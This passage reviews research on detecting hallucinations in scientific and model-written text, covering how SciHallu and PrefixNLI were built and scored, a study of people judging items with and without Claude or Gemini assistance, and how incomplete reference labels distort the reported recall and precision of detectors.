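In *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) built a test from longer passages of scientific writing, using 66,552 paragraphs from 2,377 papers in computer science, health, and the humanities and social sciences. The papers were from 2018 to 2021, before language models were in wide use, so the originals were unlikely to contain model-written errors. The researchers randomly divided the paragraphs into four equal groups and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them.

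| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| No hallucination | Light edits that keep the meaning |
| Token level | Words or phrases that make no sense or don't belong |
| Sentence level | A statement that is false or conflicts with its context |
| Paragraph level | A wider inconsistency, such as a drift in topic or major changes to the facts |

The sound paragraphs also contained edits, so a judge couldn't succeed just by spotting edits. Each faulty paragraph had a weak, medium or strong error. Weak errors barely affected the main meaning, medium ones could mislead an inattentive reader, and strong ones substantially distorted the meaning.

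GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each paragraph. For the faulty groups, a program kept the version with the lowest value of

W = (perplexity + similarity to the original + similarity to the paper's abstract) ÷ 3

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so fluent text has low perplexity. The formula favours versions that read well but differ from the original, which puts the subtlest errors at a disadvantage. A version that only drops a "may" stays very close to the original, so a cruder change would probably score better.

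DeepSeek-7B then judged whether each version contained the intended change and whether the explanation described it correctly. Three computer scientists reviewed 3,407 doubtful or unusual cases and rejected 129. They also checked 1,000 of the other cases and agreed with DeepSeek on 96.6%. The final set has 62,596 paragraphs, and people had reviewed fewer than one in ten of them. The reviewers had the explanation of each change, so their agreement shows that the errors were present but not that an ordinary reader would notice them.

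Six small open models then judged whether each paragraph contained a hallucination. The last column gives their balanced accuracy, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Sound paragraphs accepted | Token-level errors caught | Sentence-level errors caught | Paragraph-level errors caught | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 26% | 36% | 49% | 53% | 67% |
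| Llama 2 7B | 75% | 33% | 33% | 30% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 40% | 42% | 41% | 49% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 8B | 7% | 95% | 96% | 91% | 70% | 51% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 90% | 92% | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 82% | 86% | 87% | 82% | 80% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because 73% of the paragraphs are faulty. A judge that flagged every paragraph as faulty would score 73%, higher than four of the six models. DeepSeek-Qwen caught nearly every error but also flagged 93% of the sound paragraphs, so its balanced accuracy was about the same as guessing.

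In a second test, the models had to choose among the four groups. Qwen3 14B did best, with 43% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. No model correctly named more than 2.4% of the token-level errors. Hossain and colleagues conclude that these errors were the hardest to detect, but the first test doesn't support this for every model. In that test, Qwen3 14B caught 90% of them, a higher share than at paragraph level, but in the second test it named only 0.5% correctly. Its main problem was probably naming the level, and "sentence level" is an understandable answer because one wrong word can make a whole sentence false.

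The main results don't separate the three strengths of error, so they don't show how much worse the models did on the subtlest changes. Larger and newer judges could do much better on all three.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Planting errors lets researchers measure recall exactly, because they know where every error is. But Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors lack the full complexity and ambiguity of natural ones.

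Kadotani and colleagues tried to check whether their false sentences resemble real hallucinations. They hid the changed phrase in each false sentence and asked for a prediction of what belonged there. The prediction matched the planted error 3.17% of the time, about four times the rate they expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the sentences reproduce real hallucinations, but the evidence is weak because about 97% of the predictions did not match.

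Xu and colleagues' detector did well on planted errors but hardly better than guessing on natural ones, which is a stronger reason for caution.

### Where an error begins

In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to find the point where a sentence stops agreeing with its source. They call the sentence so far a prefix. A prefix counts as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole text follow from the source. If an article is about a goalkeeper called Nicky, "Former goalkeeper" is supported but "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" is not.

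The researchers labeled prefixes of a summary by locating its first unsupported phrase. They labeled a prefix supported if it ended before the phrase and unsupported if it included the whole phrase. They left out prefixes that ended partway through the phrase, because the label would be uncertain.

Their judge, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 78.1% on planted errors and 47.6% on natural errors that people had marked in model-written summaries. The two sets contain different proportions of unsupported prefixes, which affects F1, so the gap doesn't prove that natural errors are harder to find. A judge with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 25% has an F1 of 78% when half the items are faulty, but only about 40% when one in ten is. The judge beat the best comparable model on both sets, by 5 points on planted errors and 14 on natural ones.

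Hallucinations were hard to detect early in a sentence. In roughly the first third, the judge's F1 was 27.0%, compared with 4.9% for a version not trained on prefixes.

The approach suits wrong names because a single word makes the statement false, but many subtle errors have no such word. If a source says a drug may reduce pain, the prefix "The drug reduces pain" could still be followed by "according to one small study". The missing "may" becomes an error only when the sentence ends without qualification. Similarly, "Removing the handle had therefore" could still end with "little effect on the decline".

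### People with and without an AI assistant

People might be expected to catch what models miss, especially if a model helps them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 people recruited online. The study was led by researchers at Sampura Research and UC Berkeley, and the team included members from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. It covered 3,957 items from eight datasets, and three people judged each item in each of three conditions:

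- They worked alone.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three possible answers, in random order, with a short reason for each.
- Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

The study counted the most common of the three people's answers as the human answer. Two of the datasets test facts. The task in CulturalBench is to identify which of several answers to a question about a culture are true, and FACTS Search has short questions to look up on the web. The other datasets cover reasoning, deception, bias, unsafe actions and preferences between replies, so the study is only indirect evidence about errors in long texts.

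The table compares each assisted group with people working alone. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the published results.

| Condition | Correct on all items | Correct where the model was wrong | Correct where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| With Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
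| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

With an assistant, people gave more correct answers when the model was right and far fewer when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the assistant did little harm.

People often chose a wrong answer from Sonnet even when it had also offered the right one. On the deception items where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of people who picked one of its suggestions chose correctly. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Its reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have made the same mistake independently.

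In one example, two replies about how music affects hormones were nearly identical, but only one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Sonnet argued that the question seemed out of place, and all three people who saw this argument chose the reply without it. The three people working alone preferred the reply with the question, as had the person in the original conversation. The film had probably come up earlier in the conversation, in a part that neither Sonnet nor the raters could see. Sonnet's argument was reasonable given the text it had, which may be why it was convincing.

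On the factual tasks, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy on FACTS Search by 26.3 percentage points but made little difference on CulturalBench. Sonnet had no web search when it was assisting. People working alone may have searched the web for answers, and some may have stopped searching when Sonnet gave them plausible ones. The study did not record whether people used the web, so this is only a possible explanation.

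People did correct one kind of factual mistake well. Most CulturalBench questions have only one true answer, but Sonnet sometimes accepted several. When it accepted several, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it accepted exactly one, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133.

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also chose datasets on which a test model had scored below 70%, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary text.

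A conversational tone can also make people less critical of an answer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

### Errors that never enter the count

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of the items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13%. When Sonnet assisted the people, both were wrong on about 28%. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the reference answers, because the researchers accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate.

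The researchers could count shared errors because the reference answers came from a separate source. Long texts rarely come with reference answers, so researchers often have a model judge label the errors and ask people to check a sample. If the judge and the people both accept a false sentence, the benchmark records it as correct.

Suppose a collection of texts contains 100 errors. The labels mark 70, mostly wrong names and dates, and miss the other 30, which are subtle. Two detectors each flag ten sentences that contain no error.

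| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled errors caught | 63 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Unlabelled errors caught | 3 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Recall reported by the benchmark | 90% | 80% |
| True recall | 66% | 77% |
| Precision reported by the benchmark | 83% | 64% |
| True precision | 87% | 89% |

Detector B has higher true precision and recall than detector A, but its reported scores are lower on both, so a developer who trusted those scores would choose A. The benchmark leaves the 21 subtle errors that detector B caught out of its recall calculation and counts them as false alarms when calculating precision.

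Training on such labels makes the problem worse because every missed error becomes an example of sound text. The model that labelled data for Obeso and colleagues' probes missed about one planted error in five. It may have missed a larger share of natural errors, but nobody can tell because only the planted errors had known positions.

A judge can also determine which errors a dataset contains. *SciHallu* removed every version that DeepSeek-7B confidently rejected. If the model rejected a version because it missed a subtle change, that error was left out of the dataset.

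The way researchers count human answers can change a result. Shi and colleagues first had about seven answers per FACTS Search question from people working alone but about three from people with an assistant. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than one among three, so the people working alone looked better than they were. On CulturalBench, a program had discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone because of their format, which made Gemini's assistance look more useful than it was. The researchers corrected both problems before calculating the published results.

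### What helps

A judge can also help prevent errors while a model is writing. When Harary and colleagues used theirs to lower the probability of unsupported words, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters produced summaries as faithful as those of an 8-billion-parameter model, using half the memory.

Evidence seems more useful to human readers than a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, but did not test this.

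Liao and Sundar found that verification tools made chatbot users more sceptical. Scepticism helps only if users doubt false statements more than true ones.

Combining human and model judges is promising because they tend to make different mistakes. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. People working alone corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

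Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings for choosing between the human and the model answer when they disagreed. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate of the two. Confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right. For example, on 39 items about unsafe household tasks that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer.

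Researchers who label a benchmark can send disagreements to an expert, so they don't need an automatic rule. On about 28% of the items, either the person working alone or Sonnet was right and the other was wrong, and an expert with the right evidence could settle those. The expert would also need to check a sample of the items on which they agreed, to find errors that both had accepted.
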